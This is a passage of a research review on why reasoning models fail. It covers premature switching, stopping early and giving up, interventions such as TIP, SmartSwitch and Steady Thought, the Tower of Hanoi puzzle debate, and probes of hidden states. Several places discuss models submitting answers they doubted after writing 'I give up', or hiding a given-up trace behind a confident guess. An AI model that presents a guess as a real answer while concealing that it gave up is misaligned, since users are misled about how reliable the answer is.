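However, the accuracy gains do not correspond to the reductions in switching. QwQ's largest gain came on the AIME, where the penalty removed only 14% of its switching tokens. On GPQA, the penalty removed 65% of them and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. R1 lost 59% of its switching tokens and gained 1.0 point. If premature switching were the main cause of failure, we would expect larger cuts in switching to bring larger gains, although these results cover different problems and models. The average underthinking score of QwQ's wrong answers on the AIME also barely changed, from about 66 to 64.

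TIP discourages a model from leaving its current approach, whether that approach is good or bad. It may correct some answers by keeping the model on a sound approach and make others wrong by keeping it on a hopeless one, so the net gain in accuracy could understate the harm from premature switching. The gain could also overstate that harm, because a model that starts fewer approaches leaves fewer failed attempts in its trace, and these can lower accuracy even when the model was right to abandon them.

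Prompting models to persist with each idea did not help. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 instructions that included "Try to complete every idea you think of and don't give up halfway". Its AIME 2024 accuracy went from 73.8% to 72.4%, and the average gap between switching tokens shrank from 580 to 520 tokens. The model did not stay with its ideas for longer, perhaps because Wang and colleagues also asked for concise solutions and brief responses. Zhang and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a simpler instruction, to explore each idea thoroughly before moving on, and it scored 29.0%, against 28.9% without the instruction.

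### Returning to a promising thought

Zhang and colleagues designed SmartSwitch to intervene only when the abandoned thought looks good. It scans the trace for phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another approach". When one appears, a process reward model, a separate network trained to score reasoning steps, rates the preceding thought. If that thought is longer than 200 tokens, SmartSwitch splits it at paragraph breaks and uses the score of the last piece.

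If the score exceeds 0.7, the software deletes the switch and inserts a "deepen prompt" at the end of the earlier thought. This prompt calls the idea promising and tells the model to explore it thoroughly. The model then continues from the altered trace. The software intervenes at most three times per problem.

The reported gains are much larger than TIP's.

| Model | AIME 2024, standard (%) | AIME 2024, SmartSwitch (%) | AIME 2025, standard (%) | AIME 2025, SmartSwitch (%) |
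|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |

Taken at face value, these results mean SmartSwitch removed 15% to 38% of failures. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 31.3% for TIP with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Their appendix lists the persistence prompt as the template for that baseline, so that result may not test the penalty alone.

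All ten SmartSwitch scores in the table are multiples of 1/30. For example, 40.0% is 12 of a contest's 30 problems, and 36.7% is 11. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 responses per problem. Such an average can take 961 values, only 31 of which are multiples of 1/30, so it is implausible that all ten scores would be multiples of 1/30 by chance.

One possible explanation is that all 32 generations shared a random seed. They write in their appendix that they used "a fixed random seed" for each generation. A seed determines the software's random choices, so generations with the same seed would probably have been identical, and the average would amount to a single attempt per problem. If each generation had its own fixed seed, the scores in whole thirtieths remain unexplained. The standard AIME 2024 scores are not whole thirtieths, so the AIME 2024 half of the table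 may compare an average over many samples with a single run. In a single run, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error of a score can reach 9 points.

The results also depend on the exact threshold for the reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds on AIME 2024. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 61.2% without SmartSwitch, 57.3% at a threshold of 0.68, 56.0% at 0.69, 69.4% at 0.70 and 56.0% at 0.71. Only the 0.70 threshold, which the headline results use, improved average accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the reward model's scores are close together. In two worked examples, the thoughts that triggered an intervention scored between 0.705 and 0.712, so raising the threshold to 0.71 would have cancelled most of the interventions. But that should return accuracy to its level without SmartSwitch, and three of the five models scored 6 to 12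 points below that level.

Even if the gains are real, SmartSwitch adds judgement from outside the model. The reward model has 7 billion parameters, far more than the smallest model it guided, and its developers trained it to assess mathematical reasoning. A success shows that the guided model could finish an approach once the reward model had identified it as promising, but not that it could have recognised the approach itself.

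A control experiment suggests that this recognition matters more than persistence. When the software inserted the deepen prompt at every switch, up to the limit of three, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 18.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 20.0% without intervention. With the chosen reward model, it scored 36.7%. Most of that gain depended on the choice of reward model, since three others, including one with 72 billion parameters, raised the score only to between 21.1% and 24.8%.

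### Banning reflection words

If premature switching makes models lose many correct answers, banning the words that introduce switches should raise accuracy noticeably. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind TIP, tested such a ban in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, though their aim was to shorten traces. Their method, NOWAIT, gives a large negative logit to "alternatively", "another", "wait", "but", "check", "maybe" and similar words throughout the trace. It is broader and harsher than TIP because it also suppresses words that models use to check their work.

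On AIME 2024 and 2025, traces became 14% to 31% shorter while accuracy barely changed, rising by an average of 0.3 points across three models and both years. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on the 2024 contest and rose from 66.7% to 68.0% on the 2025 one. Two of the models gained 4 to 6 points on AMC 2023, an easier contest.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Penalizing "wait", "alternatively", "however" and five other expressions saved about 1,000 tokens per response, with minimal loss of accuracy at any of five difficulty levels. The paper also offers evidence that the model uses these words partly out of habit. Inserting one "wait" into a trace raised the probability of another "wait" as much as a hundredfold over the next 20 positions.

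Much of the switching and checking therefore seems to use tokens without changing the answer. Premature switching could still be harmful, because the ban may prevent some wrong answers by stopping switches and cause others by stopping checks.

NOWAIT clearly lowers accuracy in distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating traces from a stronger model. When Wang, Feng and colleagues applied it to the distilled Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, stayed roughly the same. At least some of the banned words therefore helped the distilled models reach correct answers.

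### Training a model to stay with good approaches

Peng and colleagues tried to change the model's own choice between continuing and switching. Their training method, Steady Thought, starts from thoughts that the model could complete correctly when they suppressed switching words. Each such thought yields a pair of continuations: the successful completion, $y^+$, and the text that the model originally wrote after switching, $y^-$. For a question $q$ and a thought $h$, training minimises

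$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{b}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid q,h) - \frac{b}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid q,h) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a continuation, $|y|$ is the continuation's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $b$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ sets the desired margin. The loss falls as the completion's per-token probability rises relative to the switch's. Dividing by length matters because the completions are usually much shorter than the text they replace.

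Peng and colleagues compared the trained models with several of the interventions above, averaging eight runs on AIME 2024. They also tested SEAL, which changes the model's internal activations during generation to favour carrying out steps over reflecting and switching. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unmodified | TIP | NOWAIT | SEAL | Steady Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
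| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 64.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4 | 62.5 | 49.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

In this retest, TIP raised scores by an average of 0.4 points, though one model lost 3.8. With 240 responses per model, none of the four models' changes is clearly different from zero. NOWAIT again hurt the three distilled models but did not affect Qwen3-32B.

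Steady Thought reduced failures by 5% to 20% and shortened traces by 16% to 33% in all four models. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to imitate the successful completions lowered its AIME score to 22.9% or 20.8%, depending on how Peng and colleagues arranged the data. The contrast between continuing and switching therefore seems to matter, although other training methods that used the same contrast lowered Qwen3-8B's score.

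Truncation could also explain the gains, because a model that wastes fewer tokens will finish more often under a tight limit, even if it never abandoned an approach it needed. Peng and colleagues limited every response to 14,336 tokens, and the unmodified models already averaged about 9,000 to 11,300 tokens on AIME 2024, so many responses probably reached the limit. Qwen3-32B scored 67.1% under this limit and 81.3% on the same contest in the NOWAIT experiments, which allowed 32,768 tokens. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap is twice the size of Steady Thought's largest gain.

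One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B had carried its approach to a problem about polynomial factors through to the correct values by its tenth thought at the latest, but it kept rechecking them until it ran out of tokens. After training, it answered correctly in 7,413 tokens.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether training had made the models too likely to stay with a bad approach. They started each model from a first thought that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had labeled wrong and let it continue. Training raised accuracy from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, so the trained models could evidently still leave a bad approach. Staying with the first thought could not have produced these gains. Steady Thought must therefore also help in some other way, such as by getting the model to a later good approach before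 the limit.

### How much failure the tests attribute to switching

The TIP results suggest that premature switching causes roughly 4% to 9% of AIME failures, though the retest by Peng and colleagues is compatible with no effect. SmartSwitch and Steady Thought produced higher figures, but the threshold and scoring problems make SmartSwitch's less reliable, and truncation could explain much of Steady Thought's. Switching therefore seems to cause some failures in these models, but probably no more than a tenth. Because TIP is crude, a method that reliably kept a model on its sound approaches might prevent more failures. All of these tests used open-weight models released by mid-2025, because the tests require control over a model's logits, trace or weights.

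Wang and colleagues also tried sampling eight responses per problem and keeping the shortest, which leaves the reasoning itself unchanged. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 47.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.7% to 82.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The method is no substitute for TIP because it needs eight times as many attempts, but it removed about a third of R1's failures, while TIP removed 4%. R1 could therefore solve many of the problems it failed, and most of those failures must have a cause other than the switches that TIP suppressed.

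## Cases in which models end their reasoning early

Premature switching seems to explain few of DeepSeek-R1's failures. The model may also fail because it stops trying before it has a solution. Some well-known reports of models "giving up" describe premature termination, but others describe truncation, and in one much-discussed experiment some of the puzzles had no solution.

### "I give up"

The clearest examples come from *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 594 puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly wordplay challenge on the American radio network NPR. The puzzles require only general knowledge, and a correct answer is easy to recognise. OpenAI's o1 scored 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking 45%, and DeepSeek-R1 36%.

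R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles (24%), and Claude on 18 (3%). These figures count puzzles, and in some tests Wu and colleagues drew ten responses per puzzle, so the share of individual responses that ended this way may be lower.

According to the paper, R1 often gives up and then provides "an answer that it knows is wrong". The paper's two examples support this claim to different degrees. In one, a puzzle asks for a five-letter word of two syllables that gains a syllable when its middle letter changes to the preceding letter of the alphabet ("alpha" and "aloha" would fit). R1 tried "cabin" and "bread", noted that neither worked, wrote "No. I give up." and closed the trace. It then answered "penne" and "penné", with a confident explanation. Neither word appears in the trace, so R1 had not considered or rejected this answer in writing. The answer is wrong, since changing the middle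 letter of "penne" gives "pemne", but there is no sign that R1 had recognised this.

The other example is closer to the paper's description. The puzzle asks for an eight-letter word with three syllables, each containing the letter "i" but no "i" sound (the answer is "daiquiri"). Near the end of its trace, R1 wrote that it would have to give up but needed to provide an answer, and it proposed "queueing" as "a stretch". It then gave that answer and repeated in its explanation that the fit was poor.

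Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the 142 cases resemble each example, so it is unclear how often R1 submitted an answer it had already found wrong. Submitting such an answer isn't evidence that R1 failed deliberately. In the "queueing" case, R1 had found no better answer and openly stated its doubts.

In both examples, R1 ended the trace itself. But on 50 puzzles, the trace was truncated because R1 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without producing the end-of-thinking token. On the two puzzles where this happened most, R1 failed to finish in 5 of 10 attempts. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens for these puzzles, 2 of 10 attempts on each still didn't finish.

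R1 could probably have solved some of the puzzles on which it gave up. On 242 puzzles, or 41% of the set, it was right in some attempts and wrong in others, and with ten attempts per puzzle it matched o1's accuracy. It could also recognise answers it had not found. Wu and colleagues gave it one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 69 puzzles that o1 had solved and R1 never had, and it chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But recognising an answer is much easier than finding one, and none of these results covers separately the 142 puzzles on which R1 gave up.

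More reasoning may not have helped much. R1's accuracy levelled off well before 20,000 tokens, and beyond a certain length the models repeated earlier candidates instead of producing new ones. If R1 stopped after it had run out of new candidates, stopping made little difference to its accuracy.

Models also stopped by declaring a puzzle impractical or impossible to solve. In one puzzle, twelve six-letter words must interlock in a square, and four of them are given. R1 wrote in 6 of 10 responses that solving it would take too long without computational tools, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so in 8 of 10. OpenAI's o1 claimed that the puzzle had no solution, although it has one.

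### Puzzles of adjustable size

Radio puzzles vary in difficulty in ways that experimenters cannot control. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead used four puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time without changing the rules. The last column of the table gives the approximate puzzle size at which accuracy came close to zero, though this size varied by model.

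| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 | 3 pairs |
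| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a target stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks |

The Apple researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 responses per model at each size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a solution counted as wrong if it contained a single illegal move.

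On small puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero, and drawing more samples did not help.

The number of thinking tokens at first rose with puzzle size, then began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Most traces were well below the token limit, so the models were ending their reasoning sooner on harder puzzles without having found a solution.

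Some failed traces were long even though the average length fell. Shojaee and colleagues describe traces in which Claude settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its budget without recovering.

### Objections to the puzzle experiments

The paper by Shojaee and colleagues attracted wide press coverage and several rebuttals. The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. It argues that the design of the experiments, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper and replied to critics. Critics dispute both the collapse in accuracy and the fall in thinking tokens, but most of their objections concern accuracy.

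One objection is that models ran out of room to write their answers. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a complete list of moves for $n$ disks takes about

$$10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. This comes to 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the solution for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from the revised paper. But accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list fits easily. The first wrong move in an 8-disk solution also typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before space could have become a problem.

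Lawsen accepts that the collapse happened well below the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much more they can write. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model solving Tower of Hanoi wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If the failures happened this way, they are still premature termination, since the model could have continued, and they would be evidence against the view that models are unable to solve the puzzles. However, an abbreviated list leaves out the final moves, whereas the simulator usually found errors near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues also analysed only responses in the requested format, which may have excluded abbreviated lists.

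Long solutions are also harder to write without an error. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time will write 10,000 tokens without an error only 37% of the time. Accuracy could therefore drop steeply as puzzles grow, even if the model reasons equally well at every size.

This effect seems too small to account for the results. Suppose the chance of a wrong move were always 1 in 45, which would put the average first error about where the simulator found it for 8 disks. A model would then solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time:

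$$\left(\tfrac{44}{45}\right)^{31} \approx 0.50$$

Claude's accuracy on that puzzle was nearly perfect. This calculation is not from either paper and treats errors as independent, but it suggests that wrong moves became more frequent as the puzzle grew. Random token sampling was not the cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token, accuracy still collapsed on all four puzzles, and earlier on two of them.

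Lawsen's strongest objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original paper counted every response to those puzzles as a failure. This affects both findings, because no model could have solved those puzzles and a short trace may be the right response to an impossible task. The revised paper includes only puzzles with up to five pairs. Most models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the collapse in accuracy remains. But only two larger sizes are left, so River Crossing now provides little evidence about whether effort falls after the collapse.

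Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a precise figure. The models may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise, but the result shows that they knew the method. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which is compatible with Lawsen's result. The models lacked the ability to carry out a known method over many steps without error. That changes the meaning of the accuracy result, but it doesn't explain why the traces became shorter.

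A further objection applies only to Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, although the simulator accepted either. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves. Looking for the shortest solution should make traces longer, so the original wording can't explain the fall in thinking tokens.

The fall in thinking tokens could have a more ordinary explanation that neither side tested. Shojaee and colleagues counted only the tokens in the trace, where their prompt told models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they considered. According to Lawsen, models facing a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle skip this and go straight to the final list. A model that writes the moves only in its answer uses fewer thinking tokens, even if its whole response gets longer. This could explain much of the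 fall for Tower of Hanoi, where the lists are long, but it would explain less for Checker Jumping, where accuracy collapsed on a puzzle of only 24 moves.

### Replications

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each request started from the position reached in the previous one. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from 3 to 10 disks.

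Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks. The number of tokens per request rose with the size of the puzzle while Gemini could solve it and dropped once it could not. Every request asked for the same number of moves, so the length of the answer can't explain the drop. This is better evidence of falling effort than the original experiment provides, although it covers only one model and ten trials per size. Each trial also ended at the first error, so the averages for large puzzles come mostly from requests made early in the solution.

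Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model implicitly recognised the task as infeasible. In another of their experiments, though, models failed while their token use stayed high. Two copies of Gemini that took turns proposing moves did worse than one copy alone and began to struggle at 4 disks. They often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

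River Crossing also produced no drop in token use. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved even a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It had little trouble with two-person boats, including at sizes where most of the Apple team's models had failed. The point at which accuracy collapses therefore depends heavily on the model, and a puzzle with more pairs is not necessarily harder.

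*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy still often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The paper lists reasoning traces that end prematurely among the failures. It warrants some caution because it gives parameter counts for closed models whose developers have not published them.

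### Does thinking length follow difficulty?

The puzzle results raise the question of whether models reason more on harder problems at all. In December 2025, the news site The Decoder reported on a study that seemed to show the opposite, under the headline *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. The study, by researchers at several US universities, proposes "Laws of Reasoning" for how much a model should reason. A harder version of a task should take more tokens, and two independent tasks combined into one question should take about as many tokens as the total for the two tasks done separately.

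The researchers tested ten open models on 40 tasks, each with 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most models used more tokens on the harder versions, so the headline overstates the finding. The exception was the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which thought longer about easier questions in the language tasks.

All ten models failed the test with combined tasks, which used 250 pairs of MATH500 problems, because their token use differed substantially from the total for the two problems asked separately. The Decoder reports that, in one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to answer a question that required adding and then squaring, and its accuracy on the longer question was 12.5% lower. The model seems to have thought too little about the harder question. But a combined question could reasonably take fewer tokens than its parts, because a model might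 plan or check its work once instead of twice.

The researchers also trained models on combined questions, using solutions about as long as the solutions to the separate questions put together. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the deviation from the expected length fell by 40.5%. Accuracy rose on six mathematics and science benchmarks, and the trained models did better than models with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that poorly allocated thinking had caused some of the wrong answers, although the better solutions in the training data could have helped in other ways.

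*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Because raising the effort setting or budget barely improved accuracy, it concludes that models cannot adjust how deeply they reason to the difficulty of a problem. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 97% at every effort setting while using about 8% more tokens at higher ones. But a model that already gets 97% right has little room to improve. A direct test would compare how many tokens a model uses on easy and hard problems at the same setting.

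*OckBench* (2025) makes that comparison for nine combinations of OpenAI reasoning models and settings. Token use generally rose as problems became harder, with difficulty measured by how often models solved them. Traces for the problems that models almost never solved varied greatly in length and were often long, though they should have been short if models tended to give up on problems beyond their ability. The fall in token use that the Apple researchers saw is therefore not a general rule.

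Other experiments find that models reason longer on harder problems when they are able to solve them. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2's token use grew in proportion to problem size on tasks that require combining information from the whole input, and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. It used no extra tokens on larger versions of tasks that it could solve without reasoning, such as finding the largest number in a list. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that at low, medium and high effort, gpt-oss-120b uses more tokens on arithmetic that takes people longer, such as sums that involve carrying a digit.

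### Models released in 2026

The strongest recent models think more on harder tasks, though by varying amounts. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, visual puzzles websites use to screen out bots. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest. The ratio was 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1.9 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, used at most 7% more on the hardest tasks.

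Raising the effort setting helped some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. But the amount of thinking did not distinguish strong models from weak ones. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32% of the tasks. *TuringSpace* concludes that strong models succeed because they think in the right places. The ratios don't establish this, because being better at the tasks may be what leads a model to adjust its thinking. They also can't rule out a drop in effort on the few tasks furthest beyond a model's ability, since each ratio averages across a quarter of the tasks.

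Research mathematics is a better place to look for such a drop. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 problems, all but ten of them unsolved. They rated the problems from 0 (already solved by humans) to 3 (a solution would be a major breakthrough). For all seven models with reported figures, incorrect attempts were longer on average than correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens when wrong and 43,800 when right, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39,900 when wrong and 18,400 when right.

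However, the incorrect attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became shorter as the problems became harder. Wang, Motwani and colleagues suggest that the models were giving up. This is the closest match in 2026 to the fall in effort on the Apple puzzles. DeepSeek's incorrect attempts averaged 63,000 tokens with a limit of 128,000, so fewer than half of them can have reached the limit, and the model must have ended the others itself.

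However, stopping early may not have kept the models from solving these problems. If no mathematician has found a solution, a model that stops after 40,000 tokens would probably have failed after 100,000 as well. The difficulty levels also reflect the researchers' judgment and, by their own account, are not objective. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did find new solutions to six of the unsolved problems between them, so the best models could solve some of them.

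There seems to be no published test of 2026 models on the NPR puzzles. The nearest substitute is *Darmok* (2026), which gave each model three attempts at each of seven cryptic crosswords from a championship. GPT-6 Astra completed all 21 attempts without an error, in a median time of four and a half minutes. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 were also right every time they returned a complete answer. Some of Gemini's attempts were truncated at the token limit before it produced one. Cryptic crosswords differ from radio puzzles, partly because the crossing letters help a solver check each answer, but these results give no sign of the habit that R1 showed on a quarter of the NPR puzzles.

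Models were also cut off on very hard logic puzzles. In October 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested three models on 50 extremely difficult sudokus, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour. Claude Opus 5.5 was still working on 14 of them when it reached the token limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol returned no answer on 6 and 11 puzzles, respectively, because of provider-side errors, sometimes after as long as 52 minutes. The paper counts all of these puzzles as unsolved, but the models did not end their reasoning on their own in any of these cases.

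Outside researchers can't rule out that models with hidden raw traces, such as GPT-6 Astra, sometimes give up as R1 did. Such a model could give up in its trace and present a guess as its answer, and a user would see only the guess.

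## What determines when a model stops

R1 wrote "I give up" on about a quarter of the radio puzzles, and several models reasoned for less time once the puzzles became too hard for them. To explain such stops, we need to know why a model is more likely to produce the end-of-thinking token at some points in a trace than at others. This probability depends partly on what the network has computed about its progress so far and partly on what its training rewarded.

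### The stopping margin

At each position in the trace, a model can either emit the end-of-thinking token or continue with another token. Song and colleagues compare these options using the margin $m_t$, which is the logarithm of the probability of the most likely continuing token divided by the probability of the end-of-thinking token. The margin is zero when the two tokens are equally likely, and when it is negative, the end-of-thinking token is the most likely next token.

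ThinkBrake, a method for shortening traces, stops the model once this margin is small enough. At the threshold of 0.1 used for the Qwen3 models, the end-of-thinking token must be at least 90% as likely as the most likely alternative. The best threshold for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning was 2.5, at which the token need be only 8% as likely, so the same margin can mean different things in different models.

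The margin uses a ratio because a difference in probability can mislead. Suppose a model is unsure how to continue, so its best continuation has probability 0.05 and the end-of-thinking token has 0.001. The difference is 0.049, the same as when the probabilities are 0.500 and 0.451 and the model is almost evenly split between continuing and stopping. The margin is 3.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When Song and colleagues tried a rule based on the difference, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on GPQA fell from 64.1% to 47.0%, compared with 62.6% under ThinkBrake.

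Without ThinkBrake, the software samples from the whole distribution, so a trace can end even where the margin is wide, and these small risks add up. As an invented example, suppose the end-of-thinking token has a 1% chance at each of 50 sentence endings and almost none elsewhere. The trace then has a 61% chance of getting past all 50. If training adds 2 to that token's logit, at a temperature of 1, its probability at each ending rises to about 7%, and the chance of getting past all 50 drops to 3%. A modest shift in one logit could therefore end most traces early without changing the model's mathematical ability.

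A narrow margin between stopping and continuing is also an unreliable sign that the solution is complete. With ThinkBrake, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used about a third fewer thinking tokens on the AIME, but its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on the 2024 contest and from 76.2% to 62.8% on the 2025 contest. The margin must often have been narrow at points where more reasoning would have helped. Qwen3-32B lost no accuracy on either contest, though ThinkBrake shortened its traces by only 4% to 6%.

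### Signals of a correct answer

The network computes its logits from hidden states, long lists of numbers it produces at each token. If the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, the stopping decision could depend on that information.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked in the hidden states of six open-weight models for information about whether an intermediate answer was correct. They split traces into segments at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and check the intermediate answer in each segment. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to estimate from the hidden state at the end of a segment whether its answer was correct. Many of the best probes only took a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the information was easy to extract.

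A standard score for such a probe is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Nearly every probe scored above 0.7 on new problems of the kind it was trained on. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on the AIME, though that test included only 104 intermediate answers. The probes' probability estimates were also fairly accurate, off by less than 0.1 on average in 18 of 24 combinations of model and data set.

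The probes did worse on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on grade-school word problems scored 0.82 on problems of that kind, 0.69 on the AIME and 0.56 on logic questions. Even a probe trained on the logic questions scored only 0.67 on them. A single general signal of correctness should have carried over better.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used a probe to end R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above 0.85. This saved about 24% of the tokens on MATH problems, while accuracy fell from 88.6% for full traces to 88.2%. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the model did not fully use when stopping on its own.

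A probe can't show whether the network uses the information. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide some causal evidence in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a model on CountDown, a task of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, stopped the model from checking its answers. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model, but checking a result against a known target is much easier than checking most solutions.

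### Searching for confident traces

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for a stopping signal in the probability of the whole trace. Their search keeps several candidate traces, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and retains the candidates with the highest average log-probability:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

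The search ends when a candidate produces the end-of-thinking token. Huang and colleagues compared this search with a version that ranked candidates only by the probability of their latest token. They tested both with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems, keeping four candidates at a time.

| Method | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Ranking by latest token, stopping once the end-of-thinking token is among the 8 most likely | 79% | 1,712 |
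| Ranking by latest token, stopping once it is among the 4 most likely | 89% | 2,176 |
| Ranking by whole-trace average | 92% | 2,213 |

Ranking by the whole-trace average gave shorter and more accurate traces than ordinary sampling. As the number of candidates grew, the end-of-thinking token also came to rank first among the options when it appeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly encode when to stop, but that sampling one token at a time hides this. Their search can keep a trace of likely tokens even if its ending is unlikely, whereas ordinary sampling would rarely choose that ending.

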